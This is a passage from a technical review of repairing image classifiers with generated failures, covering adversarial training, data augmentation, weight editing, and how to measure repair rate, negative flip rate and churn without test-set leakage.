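Fine-tuning only on generated failures can cause new errors on ordinary images. The last layer of a classifier adds a constant, called a bias, to each class's score. Suppose that every failure is a 3 that the classifier reads as a 7, with a probability of 0.98 for 7 and 0.02 for 3. The score for 7 is then ln(0.98 / 0.02) ≈ 3.9 higher than the score for 3, so raising the bias for 3 by 4 corrects all the failures. It also makes the classifier read a real 7 as a 3 whenever it had given 7 a probability below about 98% and 3 the rest. Nothing counteracts this change unless the loss also includes ordinary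 7s. Their loss then rises, and the next update lowers the bias again.

A classifier can also forget one kind of generated image while training on another. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018), a network trained on PGD attacks with more and more steps became less accurate on images from the earlier, weaker attacks. The paper addressed this by building each batch from equal numbers of images at every attack strength, from zero steps (unaltered images) up to the current maximum. This suggests that a repair done in several rounds should keep the failures from earlier rounds in the training data.

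### How far, how long and which layers

The learning rate and the number of epochs together limit how far the weights can move from their starting values. Slack and colleagues used three epochs for digits and five for house numbers and traffic signs, because training had converged by then. In *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) started from a trained network but ran 100 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1, which is closer to training from scratch. A long run at a high rate may correct failures that a short run at a low rate would leave, but it may also undo much of the original training.

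The choice of validation images also affects when training stops. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* stopped its adversarial runs when accuracy on ordinary validation images had not improved for seven epochs. That rule can end training while accuracy on altered images is still rising, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues switched to altered validation digits. For a repair, it makes sense to track accuracy on both ordinary and generated validation images, and to make the generated ones from seeds that training did not use.

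Developers can also update only the last layer and freeze the rest of the network. The traffic-sign classifier that Slack and colleagues used is a ResNet18, whose last layer turns 512 internal signals into scores for 43 classes. That layer has 22,059 of the network's roughly 11.2 million weights, or 0.2%. Training it is fast, and the 512 signals for each image stay the same. But if a 50 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign produce nearly the same signals, no choice of last-layer weights will separate them reliably. Updating every layer can change those signals, but it changes them for all images.

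You et al. compared 16 methods and found that methods adjusting the whole model corrected more errors than those targeting particular layers or neurons. The two methods that target layers relied on a search and a constraint solver, so the comparison does not directly test fine-tuning the last layer.

### Generating images once or at every step

Slack and colleagues generated their images once, before fine-tuning began. A fixed set takes little compute and lets people check every label. However, the classifier sees the same images in every epoch and can memorize them. The images also reflect the weaknesses of the original weights, which change during fine-tuning.

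The generator can also run at every training step against the current weights, as Kurakin and colleagues did. Nobody can then check the labels by hand, so the method is limited to changes small enough to preserve them. Generating new images at each step also doesn't prevent the classifier from overfitting to the generator. When Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM images, the classifier became more accurate on altered images than on unaltered ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change, and they concluded that the classifier had learned to recognize the change and infer the label from it. They call this label leaking and avoided it by moving each image towards the class the classifier gave the lowest probability.

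In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin et al. found that training with a single perturbation size, ε, made the network resistant only to that size, so they drew a new ε for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

One experiment used only ordinary images for up to the first 40,000 of about 150,000 training steps, then added adversarial images. The delay changed final accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.2 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy on strongly altered images by up to 4 points. Fine-tuning a finished network adds adversarial images even later, so it may lose more accuracy on strongly altered images.

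### Adversarial training as the limiting case

Adversarial training takes these choices to their extreme. To derive it from the mixed loss, divide the loss by 1 + λ, which gives the ordinary images a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the generated ones λ/(1 + λ). As λ grows without limit, the ordinary term disappears. Next, use every training image as a seed, and regenerate its altered copy at every step. Finally, instead of accepting any altered copy that fails, look for the one with the highest loss. The result is the formula that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard statement of the problem:

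min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, E is the average over labelled images (x, y), and δ is a change to the image from the allowed set S, which usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images.

The four-pixel classifier used earlier to illustrate FGSM shows the difference. It gave the correct label for the image of a 3 a probability of 0.85, a loss of 0.17. The worst change with ε = 0.25 lowered the probability to 0.49, a loss of 0.72. Ordinary training tries to reduce the loss of 0.17, and adversarial training the loss of 0.72. Since δ = 0 is always an allowed change, the worst-case loss can't be lower than the ordinary loss. Pushing the worst-case loss towards zero would therefore make the classifier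 right on the unaltered images too, without a separate loss term for them.

In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximization. For each batch, the procedure runs PGD on every image, then takes a normal gradient step on the resulting images. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8 and 7 steps of size 2, on the 0–255 scale.

Updating the weights on attacked images might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst change to each image shifts when the weights do. Mądry and colleagues justify the update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that when the loss is smooth, the gradient taken at the exact worst change gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, since their networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but their experiments still support the method. The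 loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses were close together. There could still be a much worse change that gradient methods rarely find.

Training on adversarial images can also require a larger network than training on ordinary ones. A digit classifier with only 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers could learn the task from ordinary images, but when Mądry and colleagues trained it against PGD, it predicted the same class for every image. For this reason, they made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider. A compact classifier already in use may be too small for this kind of training.

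The argument that ordinary images don't need a separate loss term also depends on a low worst-case loss, which real networks often don't reach. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports that training on a mixture of ordinary and PGD images gives better results than the literal min-max problem and helps maintain accuracy on ordinary images. Long adversarial training can also overfit to the attacked copies of the training images, a problem known as robust overfitting.

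### What adversarial training costs

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. Training with 7 steps therefore takes 8 forward-backward passes per batch instead of 1, and training with 40 steps takes 41. Running time rises less steeply. From the timings in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), an epoch on MNIST takes about 13 seconds with 3 PGD steps and about 110 seconds with 40. These figures imply 5 or 6 seconds for an ordinary epoch, so 40-step training takes about 20 times as long.

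*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reduces the computation needed for adversarial training. One backward pass can compute gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so the method trains on each batch several times in a row and updates both on every pass. It divides the number of epochs by the number of repeats to keep the total computation the same. On CIFAR-10, it came close to the robustness of PGD training and ran 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. However, *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that it still takes over 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet, compared with minutes and hours, respectively, for standard training.

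Using a single attack step takes even less computation, but it can fail abruptly. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero within a few epochs while accuracy against FGSM rises, sometimes above the accuracy on ordinary images. In one network trained with ε = 8/255, FGSM accuracy was still high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. Teymourian and colleagues attribute this to the fixed size of the change, which lets the network fit the narrow region that the attack reaches, so they vary the step size during training.

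A third way to save time is to attack fewer images. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, ran PGD on a quarter of each batch and added a loss on the whole unaltered batch. They favoured images for which the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class had nearly equal scores. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against PGD was 40.3%, compared with 38.0% when they attacked every image and 30.2% when they chose the quarter at random. Training time fell by 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes. A drawback for repair is that this rule favours borderline cases, whether narrowly right or narrowly wrong, so it seldom picks an image that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

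### Spreading a few failures over many images

PGD can generate new failures on demand during training. Failures collected from a deployed system are scarcer, and two methods from 2020 use a few of them to alter the whole training set.

*DeepRepair* (2020) uses style transfer, which gives one image the colours and textures of another while keeping its content. The method clusters failing images and transfers their style to training images. If a classifier fails on photographs taken in fog, for example, the method can make a foggy version of every truck photograph in the training set. Each new image keeps the label of the original, so a few failures can yield thousands of labelled images. The approach suits failures caused by lighting, weather or camera noise better than those caused by an unusual pose or shape, because style transfer doesn't change an object's pose or shape.

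Ren and colleagues' few-shot guided mixing (FSGMix) adjusts the settings of ordinary data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of images. It uses seven operations: automatic contrast, rotation, solarizing (inverting the bright pixels) and their four combinations. The augmented image is a weighted blend of the seven results:

Î = Σᵢ wᵢ · Oᵢ(I)

where Oᵢ is an operation and wᵢ its weight. For each failing image, the method uses gradient descent to find the weights whose blend the classifier gets right. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model to all the weight vectors, draws new weights from it, and makes two blended copies of each training image. The fine-tuning loss is the cross-entropy on the original image plus a penalty on differences between the predictions for the original and the two copies.

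This argument has a weak step, because the method learns blends that turn a failing image into one the old classifier recognizes, and the same blends may not make a training image resemble the failures. The test also favoured the method, since Ren and colleagues created the failures from CIFAR-10 test images using the same seven operations the method chooses from. They also kept the model with the highest test accuracy, and both FSGMix and DeepRepair are among the methods that You and colleagues say misuse test data. Even with these advantages, FSGMix correctly classified only 27% of the other misclassified images, though this was more than the 15% reached by plain fine-tuning on the same data.

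### Generators that adapt during training

DeepRepair and FSGMix analyse the failures once, before fine-tuning starts. Two methods from 2025 update their generated images as the classifier changes.

*GenDataAgent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, adapted to the classifier's training photographs. The method first fine-tunes the classifier on real images alone for 30 epochs, saving a copy every 10. In each round after that, it selects the training images for which the classifier gives the correct class the lowest probability. Llama-2, a language model, rewrites each selected image's caption into several slightly different scenes, for example changing a cat on a couch to a cat on a velvet cushion. Stable Diffusion then generates images of the new scenes. The method discards some of these images and fine-tunes the classifier on the rest together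 with the real images.

The filter measures how much the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels varies across the three saved copies of the network. Li and colleagues expect this variation to be large for images that resemble the real data, because the network learns from them, so they discard the images with the lowest variation in each class. The filter doesn't check whether the label is correct. The ranking has a similar weakness, since a mislabeled training photograph will often get a low probability and may be selected as a hard case.

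With a ResNet-50 classifier, the method raised ordinary test accuracy on six datasets by 0.8 to 3.6 percentage points over training on real data alone. Part of that gain comes from having more images of any kind. When Li and colleagues kept the adapted generator and the rewritten captions but replaced the selection and the filter with a similarity search, the full method was ahead by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. The generated images resemble images that are hard for the classifier but don't have to fool it, so training on them targets its errors less directly than training on confirmed failures.

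Once training begins, GenDataAgent changes the captions but not its generator. *Instruct Where the Model Fails* (Ma, Chen et al., 2025) changes both. Between epochs, its method detects the classifier's failures and uses a captioning model to find where the generated images differ from the original data. It then rewrites the captions and fine-tunes the diffusion model to avoid producing images that make the classifier overfit. In tests on classifiers that must learn new classes in succession from a few examples each, the method gave higher accuracy than images from unadapted generators such as Stable Diffusion and GPT-4o. Updating the captions and generator during training can target the classifier's current weaknesses, but if the captioning model misdescribes an image, the error may affect both the generator and the training set.

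### Editing the weights directly

Direct weight editing needs no new images beyond the failures. The developer locates the neurons or layers most responsible for a set of errors and changes only those. Arachne works this way, and other methods differ in how they locate the fault. According to You and colleagues, NeuRecover searches the training history for a point when the network still classified the image correctly, and compares the weights from that point with the current ones. I-REPAIR uses gradients to find the weights that affect failing images more than correct ones and updates them by backpropagation. It is in effect fine-tuning restricted to a few weights, and it was designed for cases where the original training set is no longer available.

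*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair step that doesn't use gradients. The method estimates how much each neuron contributes to the wrong output in the faulty network and in a clean one, then picks the layers, and within them the neurons, where the two differ most. An evolutionary search tries changes to those neurons and keeps the ones that remove the fault with little loss of accuracy, typically under 2%. The comparison works well for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a network, because a clean version may exist, but there is often no clean version of a classifier that merely misreads some 3s.

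In You and colleagues' comparison, neuron-level methods corrected more errors than layer-level ones. Like the whole-model methods, both did worse as networks grew larger.

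## How should improvement on previously misclassified images be measured?

Testing a fine-tuned classifier only on images that the old classifier got wrong can't show whether it improved overall. The old classifier scores 0% on these images because they were chosen because it misclassified them, so no change to the model can lower the score, and even a change that makes the model worse overall can raise it. *DeepRepair* measures success this way. For each of 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog or noise, it collects altered CIFAR-10 photographs that the classifier misclassifies and scores the repaired classifier on a portion of them.

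Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and every trained copy of a classifier gets 9,000 of them right, gets 400 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 600. The first copy makes about 700 errors, 400 on the hard images and 300 on the borderline ones. A second copy is trained on the same data with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. It gets about 150 of those 300 borderline images right, so it scores 150/700, or 21%, on the first copy's errors. But it also misclassifies about 150 images that the first copy got right, so its overall accuracy is about the same. A test on the old errors alone misses these new errors.

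### Repair rate, negative flip rate and accuracy

Measuring both effects takes two numbers. The repair rate is the share of test images the old model got wrong that the new model gets right. The negative flip rate is the share of all test images that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The term "negative flip rate" comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which studied what users lose when a company replaces one image classifier with another. In the example above, the repair rate is 21% and the negative flip rate is 1.5%.

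The two rates determine the change in accuracy. Suppose that the old model makes E errors on N test images, and that the new model corrects A of them and breaks B images that used to be right. The new model then makes E − A + B errors, so accuracy rises by (A − B)/N. Writing A/N as (E/N) × (A/E) gives

change in accuracy = (old error rate × repair rate) − negative flip rate

For the two copies above, this is 7% × 21.4% − 1.5% = 0.

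The accuracy gained from repairs is the repair rate multiplied by the old error rate, which is small for a good classifier, so a large repair rate may amount to only a few images. Accuracy stays the same when the repair rate equals the negative flip rate divided by the old error rate. A classifier with a 2.1% error rate that newly misclassifies 0.37% of the test images after fine-tuning has to correct 17.6% of its old errors to keep the same accuracy.

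The formula can also be used to check published results, since any three of its numbers determine the fourth. You and colleagues define the repair rate as the number of corrected images divided by the number of all test images, but their results fit only if the divisor is the number of previously misclassified images. Their classifier got 2.1% of the MNIST test digits wrong, so no method could score above 2.1% under their definition, yet they report 22.54% for DeepRepair.

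Other papers use slightly different measures. Tokui and colleagues report a break rate, which divides the broken images by the number the old model got right instead of by all test images. They warn against comparing it directly with the repair rate. On You and colleagues' MNIST test set, a 1% break rate means 49 newly misclassified images, while a 1% repair rate means one corrected image. Sotoudeh and Thakur ask for locality, which means the repaired network behaves like the old one on images unlike those it was repaired on. Read strictly, this also rules out improvements on those other images.

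### How many errors come right without new images?

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured churn, the share of test images on which two models give different answers, including two different wrong answers. They trained the same ResNet-56 network on CIFAR-10 ten times, varying only the random elements of training. Accuracy averaged 93.97% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, but two runs disagreed on 5.72% of the test images on average. A second run gave a different answer on 2.62% of the images that the first had classified correctly and on 53.8% of those it had misclassified.

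These figures are enough to calculate the repair rate. One run classifies about 9,397 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and another run gets 2.62% of those, or 246 images, wrong. Because the two runs are equally accurate on average, the second must also correct about 246 of the first run's 603 errors, which is a repair rate of 41% without any new images. About 80 more of the first run's errors change to a different wrong answer.

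The table applies the same arithmetic to other experiments in which the classifier received no new images. Yan and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on the same ImageNet photographs and got almost identical error rates, 30.24% and 30.29%. They also fine-tuned two networks from the same pretrained weights on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Tokui and colleagues compared a VGG16 network after nine and after ten epochs on the same CIFAR-10 images.

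| Update with no new images | Old error rate | Negative flip rate | Implied repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, second training run (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 6.0% | 2.5% | 41% |
| CIFAR-100, second training run (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 26.7% | 8.4% | 31% |
| ImageNet, second training run (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 24.0% | 4.5% | 19% |
| ImageNet, second training run (Yan and colleagues) | 30.2% | 6.4% | 21% |
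| iNaturalist, second fine-tuning run (Yan and colleagues) | 40.7% | 7.8% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, one more epoch (Tokui and colleagues) | 19.0% | 4.9% | 25% |

The last row most resembles repair by fine-tuning, because the network kept its weights and trained for one more epoch. On average, that epoch corrected 477 of the 10,000 test images and introduced errors on 487.5 others. Across all nine combinations of network and dataset that Tokui and colleagues tried, one more epoch corrected between 8% and 37% of the old errors. These networks had trained for only ten epochs and many were still far from their best accuracy, so a fully trained network with a low learning rate would probably change less.

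A classifier can have a respectable repair rate even when its overall error rate rises. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on some of the ImageNet classes and then a new one on a larger set of classes. On the original classes, the error rate rose from 25.55% to 28.40%, and the negative flip rate was 9.15%. These figures imply that the new network corrected about a quarter of the old network's errors on those classes.

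Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried this with a smaller network, a ResNet-32. Two runs on CPUs disagreed on 7.96% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Using the same starting weights cut this to 5.74%, and also using the same batches in the same order cut it to zero. On GPUs, which most people use for training, 3.7% of the answers differed even with both matched, because the hardware does not calculate in exactly the same way each time. A repair also adds images, so its batches can never match those of the original run.

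Changing the training data also causes churn. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied this for small networks that classify molecules and materials. They trained each network on a bootstrap sample, which is a random sample of the training set, drawn with repeats and as large as the original. Across nine datasets, two such networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on the class of 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples. These datasets had at most a few thousand training examples, so the rates may be lower for image classifiers with large training sets. Still, every repair on new images changes the training data, so some answers will change for reasons unrelated to what those images show.

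### A worked example: 105 misread digits

You et al. tested DeepRepair on a LeNet5 classifier that got 97.90% of 5,000 MNIST test digits right, leaving 105 errors. DeepRepair's repair rate was 22.54%, so it fixed about 24 of those errors. Its negative flip rate was 0.37%, which means the classifier began to misclassify about 18 digits it had previously got right. Accuracy rose to 98.01%, a gain of about five digits.

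So someone could accurately describe the same experiment by saying that the method fixed more than a fifth of the errors or that it improved accuracy by 0.11 points. In the same comparison, Arachne, which edits a few weights, corrected about 13 digits but misclassified about 20 that the model had previously classified correctly, so its repair rate was positive even though its accuracy fell.

McNemar's test for paired results shows how easily chance could produce 24 corrections and 18 new errors. It ignores images that both models got right or both got wrong. If the two models were equally accurate, each of the 42 remaining images would be as likely to be a correction as a new error, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 18 would occur 44% of the time (p = 0.44). With 18 new errors, a method would need about 34 corrections, a repair rate of 32%, to reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05.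 If the rates stayed as they are, reaching it would take a test set of roughly 25,000 digits.

This is only an illustration, because the counts are averages over three runs, not results from one model. The variation between runs supports the same conclusion, since accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, slightly more than the whole gain of 0.11, and the repair rate had a standard deviation of 5.18 points. The small number of errors adds further uncertainty. Even for a single model, 24 repairs out of 105 errors are compatible with a true repair rate of about 16% to 32%.

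McNemar's test also treats the images as independent, but errors often aren't. In *DeepGD*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) argue that many misclassified images share one underlying cause, and that counting each image separately can mislead. They group these images by their visual features and count each group as one fault. If ten of the 24 corrected digits were 4s with the same open top, they would be closer to one success than to ten, and the p-value would overstate the evidence. Reporting how many groups of errors improved, alongside the number of images, would help.

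Finally, the test compares two trained models. A low p-value would mean that the new model is probably better than the old one, but another run of the same method might not produce a better model. To evaluate the method, researchers have to repeat the whole repair several times and measure how much the results vary.

### Keeping test images out of the repair

All of this assumes that the test images were not used in the repair. Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches training or model selection.

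*DeepRepair* is one of the methods that You and colleagues criticized for this, and the effects in its case differ in direction. It made its corrupted images from the 10,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set, with five strengths of each corruption. Under one type of noise, a WideResNet classifier misclassified 24,026 of the 50,000 corrupted images. The researchers drew 1,000 of these at random for the repair and kept the other 23,026 for evaluation. The same photograph could therefore appear in both sets, for instance with weak noise in the repair set and strong noise in the evaluation set. Roughly 6% to 16% of the evaluation images would share a photograph with the repair set, depending on how the failures were spread over the photographs.

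DeepRepair takes only colours and textures from the failing images, so the shared photographs probably helped it little. They may have helped the general augmentation methods in the comparison more, since those were fine-tuned on images that included the 1,000 failures. The researchers also chose the starting model for its high accuracy on the test set. That accuracy was probably inflated a little by chance, so it would tend to drop after any further training, which makes a repair look slightly worse than it is.

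Choosing the final model by its test accuracy can overstate the improvement. Suppose a researcher saves ten equally good versions of a repaired classifier, and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.118 points, as in You and colleagues' three MNIST runs. The best of the ten will score about 0.18 points above the mean on average, which is more than the 0.11 points that DeepRepair gained.

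You and colleagues avoided this by dividing each dataset into four parts. For MNIST, they had 54,000 training digits, 6,000 validation digits, 5,000 repair digits for finding failures, and 5,000 test digits. The repair and test digits were halves of the original test set, so only 105 errors remained for measuring the repair, which reduced the measurement's statistical power.

For ImageNet, they used 50,000 of the training photographs as the validation set, but their pretrained DenseNet121 had presumably already seen them. Its accuracy on those photographs would therefore be a poor guide to which repaired version does best on new ones.

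A generated image should go in the same split as its seed, the photograph it was made from. If the seed is in the test set, as DeepXplore's seeds were, training on the altered copy exposes the classifier to the content of a test photograph. Researchers who want to keep the test set intact should first assign each photograph to one split, then generate images for repair only from the repair split. Images that a diffusion model makes from a text prompt have no seed, but developers still need separate sets for training, choosing a model and testing. If a particular prompt or cluster exposed the failure, they should set aside some prompts or clusters as well.

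### Control conditions

Even a clean test set does not separate the effect of the generated images from the effect of further training. Separating them requires a control, in which a copy of the old classifier is fine-tuned in the same way but without the generated images. The control should use the same number of updates, learning rate and rule for choosing the final version. If generated images fill half of every fine-tuning batch, ordinary training images should fill that half in the control.

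This matters most when the original classifier was not fully trained. Tokui and colleagues note that their baseline networks had not trained for enough epochs, so more training would improve them with or without the repair images. They therefore started their retrained networks from the initial state and gave them the same ten epochs as the baseline. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, retraining corrected 36% of the old errors but misclassified 5.1% of the images that had been right. The corrections added 6.9 points of accuracy and the new errors removed 4.1, so accuracy rose from 80.9% to 83.7%. Churn usually causes about as many new errors as it corrects, so it may account for a large part of the 6.9 points. A control retrained without the added images would measure that part.

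A second control should receive as many new images as the repaired classifier, but these images should not be selected for being misclassified. The GenDataAgent experiments suggested that extra data helps by itself. Yan and colleagues trained one ImageNet classifier on half of the photographs in each class and another on all of them. The error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, with a negative flip rate of about 4%, so the second classifier corrected roughly 30% of the first one's errors without any search for failures.

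Suppose, with invented figures, that the repaired classifier corrects 40% of the old errors, the control with no new images corrects 25%, and the control with untargeted images corrects 33%. Then 8 points come from having more images and 7 from choosing images that the classifier got wrong. Reporting only the 40% would make the benefit of targeting look more than five times as large as it was.

Researchers can also use the controls to choose which errors to count. In the example at the start of this section, 300 of the old model's 700 errors were on borderline images. If researchers train five controls and keep only the images that the old model and all five controls get wrong, about 9 of the 600 borderline images would remain, along with the 400 hard ones. A sixth control would score only about 1% on this set, compared with 21% on the old model's 700 errors. A repaired classifier that scored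 20% on it would have fixed far more of these errors than retraining alone does. Real images don't divide so neatly into borderline and hard, so some improvement would still come from chance, and the sixth control is needed to measure it.

Even one extra training run can reveal a lot about which predictions are unstable. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked their test examples by how much a single retraining changed the prediction. The top 30% of that ranking contained between 58% and 100% of the examples whose predicted class changed, depending on the dataset. They compared methods on a fixed test set, training each method ten times, which is a good model for repair studies. Ten runs give 45 pairs of runs, but each run appears in nine of them, so the margin of error should not be calculated as if the pairs were independent.

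### Attacking the new model

Testing the new classifier on held-out images that the old one misclassified shows whether those mistakes have gone away, but not whether the new classifier makes as many mistakes on other images. This is especially important for gradient attacks, because the new classifier may be as easy to fool with a fresh search as the old one was.

The same thing can happen to individual images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips to what it calls robustness negative flips, in which the classifier loses its resistance to attack on an image after an update. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show these losses, because the classifier may still classify the unaltered image correctly.

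The remedy is to run the same generator against the old classifier, the controls and the repaired one, with the same settings, search-time limit and held-out seeds, including seeds on which earlier searches failed. Suppose it finds failures from 600 of 1,000 seeds for the old classifier, 590 for a control and 350 for the repaired classifier. The old classifier's score is no longer zero by construction, and the control shows that churn explains about 10 of the 250-seed drop in failures. People also need to label the failures from each classifier without seeing the intended class, because a generator that has to search harder to fool the repaired classifier may make more images that really do show something other than the intended class.

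## Does the classifier learn to correct the weakness or only the generated cases?

Training a classifier on an altered image of a 3 until it labels the image correctly can change the network in several ways. The classifier may memorise that one image. It may learn to recognise the marks a particular generator leaves, as Kurakin and colleagues' network did when it inferred labels from the FGSM pattern. Or it may come to rely on features of a 3 that survive many kinds of alteration, which would correct the weakness.

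Testing the fine-tuned classifier on new images can show what it has learned. If it has only memorised its training images, it will fail on new images from the same generator. If it has learned artifacts specific to that generator, it will do well on those images but fail on images from a different generator. Running the generator again against the fine-tuned classifier is a much harder test than reusing held-out images that fooled the original classifier.

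### Held-out images that fooled the old classifier

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, reported one of the largest gains on held-out failures. They wanted to save labelling effort by finding the images that a classifier is most likely to get wrong, so they gave each image t the score

ξ(t) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class i. If someone drew two classes at random according to these probabilities, ξ would be the chance that the two draws differed. With three classes, probabilities of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) give a score of 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.64, and probabilities of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) give 0.34. The score is highest when every class has the same probability, so a high score usually marks an image close to the boundary between classes. Computing it takes one pass through the network and no label.

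Feng and colleagues used four datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST) and two classifiers for each. They altered the test images with four attacks, including FGSM, and split the resulting adversarial images into a retraining half and an evaluation half. They ranked the retraining half by ξ, added the top 10% to the original training set and retrained. Accuracy on the evaluation half started at 0 because it contained only images the original classifier had misclassified. After retraining, it averaged 96% across the eight classifiers. For LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, adding about 2,000 images was enough for the retrained version to classify nearly all of about 20,000 held-out adversarial digits correctly.

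The same experiment with images ranked by neuron coverage gave average accuracies of 83% to 85%. Coverage is a poor way to rank images, partly because a few images can reach the maximum. In one test on MNIST, 22 of the 10,000 test digits activated every neuron that the full set did, so the other 9,978 added no coverage.

The 96% looks like strong evidence that the classifier learned something general about the attacks. Most test images had about four adversarial versions, one for each attack, so the two halves probably contain versions of the same seed, but this leak is too small to explain the result. With a random split and random selection, each of the three other versions of an evaluation image would have had a 5% chance of being among the added images, so only about 14% of evaluation images would have shared a seed with any of them.

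A more serious problem is that Feng and colleagues generated every evaluation image by attacking the old weights. PGD images often fail to fool networks other than the one they were made to attack. Retraining changes the weights, so the retrained network may classify many of the old adversarial images correctly whatever it trained on. Feng and colleagues could have measured this effect by retraining a copy without adversarial images, but they did not. The nearest substitute is retraining on images chosen by the coverage rankings, some of which they found were worse than random order at picking out errors. Even those images raised accuracy from 0 to about 84%, so the uncertainty score accounts for only about 12 of the 96 points gained.

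*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) compares selecting retraining images by uncertainty with selecting them at random. The researchers ranked images by several measures of uncertainty, including the highest class probability, and retrained on the most uncertain ones. The best measures raised accuracy by up to 80% more than random selection did on one dataset and up to 29% more on another. These figures are relative, so if random selection added one percentage point, an 80% larger gain would be 1.8 points.

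Uncertainty is a weaker guide to adversarial failures than to ordinary ones. The altered 3 that the classifier read as a 7 with a probability of 0.98 has a DeepGini score of only about 0.04, so it would rank near the bottom. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, measured how early different rankings place the misclassified images, on a scale where 1 means that all of them come first. For a CIFAR-10 classifier on ordinary test images, random order scored 0.528 and DeepGini 0.942. On adversarial versions, random order scored 0.748, because the classifier misclassified far more of the images, and DeepGini only 0.836. DeepGini therefore closed 88% of the gap between random and perfect order on ordinary images but 35% on adversarial ones.

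As a result, images near the top of the ranking tend to be borderline errors, which a small weight update can correct. Correcting them is weak evidence that training can correct confident errors. The evaluation half in Feng and colleagues' experiment included confident errors, and the retrained classifiers got most of those right too, although perhaps only because the weights had changed.

### New images from the same regions

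In *Defuse*, Slack and colleagues tested their fine-tuned classifiers on a different kind of held-out image, the second set of 256 images from each region of failures in the VAE's latent space. The table shows accuracy on these images. For comparison, they also fine-tuned on the individual failures that the search had found, labeled by paid workers, instead of on images drawn from the regions.

| Dataset | Regions | Original classifier | Tuned on individual failures | Tuned on images from the regions |
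|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 29.1% | 58.3% | 96.4% |
| SVHN | 6 | 31.2% | 65.4% | 99.9% |
| German traffic signs | 8 | 27.8% | not tested | 85.6% |

This test has an advantage over Feng and colleagues' because a bad update could have lowered the score. The researchers selected regions rather than single misclassified images, and every image drawn from a region counts, including those that the original classifier got right. The original classifiers therefore score well above zero.

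The classifiers clearly did more than memorise, since none of the test images were in the training set. However, the regions are small. Slack and colleagues wanted every image in a region to show the same class, so before sampling they multiplied the variance of each cluster by 0.5 on MNIST and by 0.01 on the other two datasets. A factor of 0.01 shrinks the typical distance from a cluster's centre to a tenth of what it was. The house-number classifier could therefore score 99.9% by learning one label for each of six tight clusters.

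The comparison with individual failures also favours images from the regions, because the test images come from the same distributions. Slack and colleagues conclude that the clustering step is critical, but the result could also mean that training on test-like images works better than training on somewhat different ones, which would be true with any generator. A fairer test would have measured both classifiers on failures that neither method had sampled, such as those from a second run of the search with different random noise.

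The test also covers only regions that the original classifier got wrong, not any that a new search might find.

### Why failures return when the search starts again

A classifier can correct an old failure without becoming any harder to fool. Suppose a classifier looks at two pixels, a and b, and predicts 3 when the score s = 4a + b − 2 is positive. An image of a 3 with pixels (0.6, 0.6) has a score of 1. FGSM with ε = 0.25 lowers both pixels to 0.35, since both have positive weights. The score falls to 1.4 + 0.35 − 2 = −0.25, so the classifier gets the altered image wrong.

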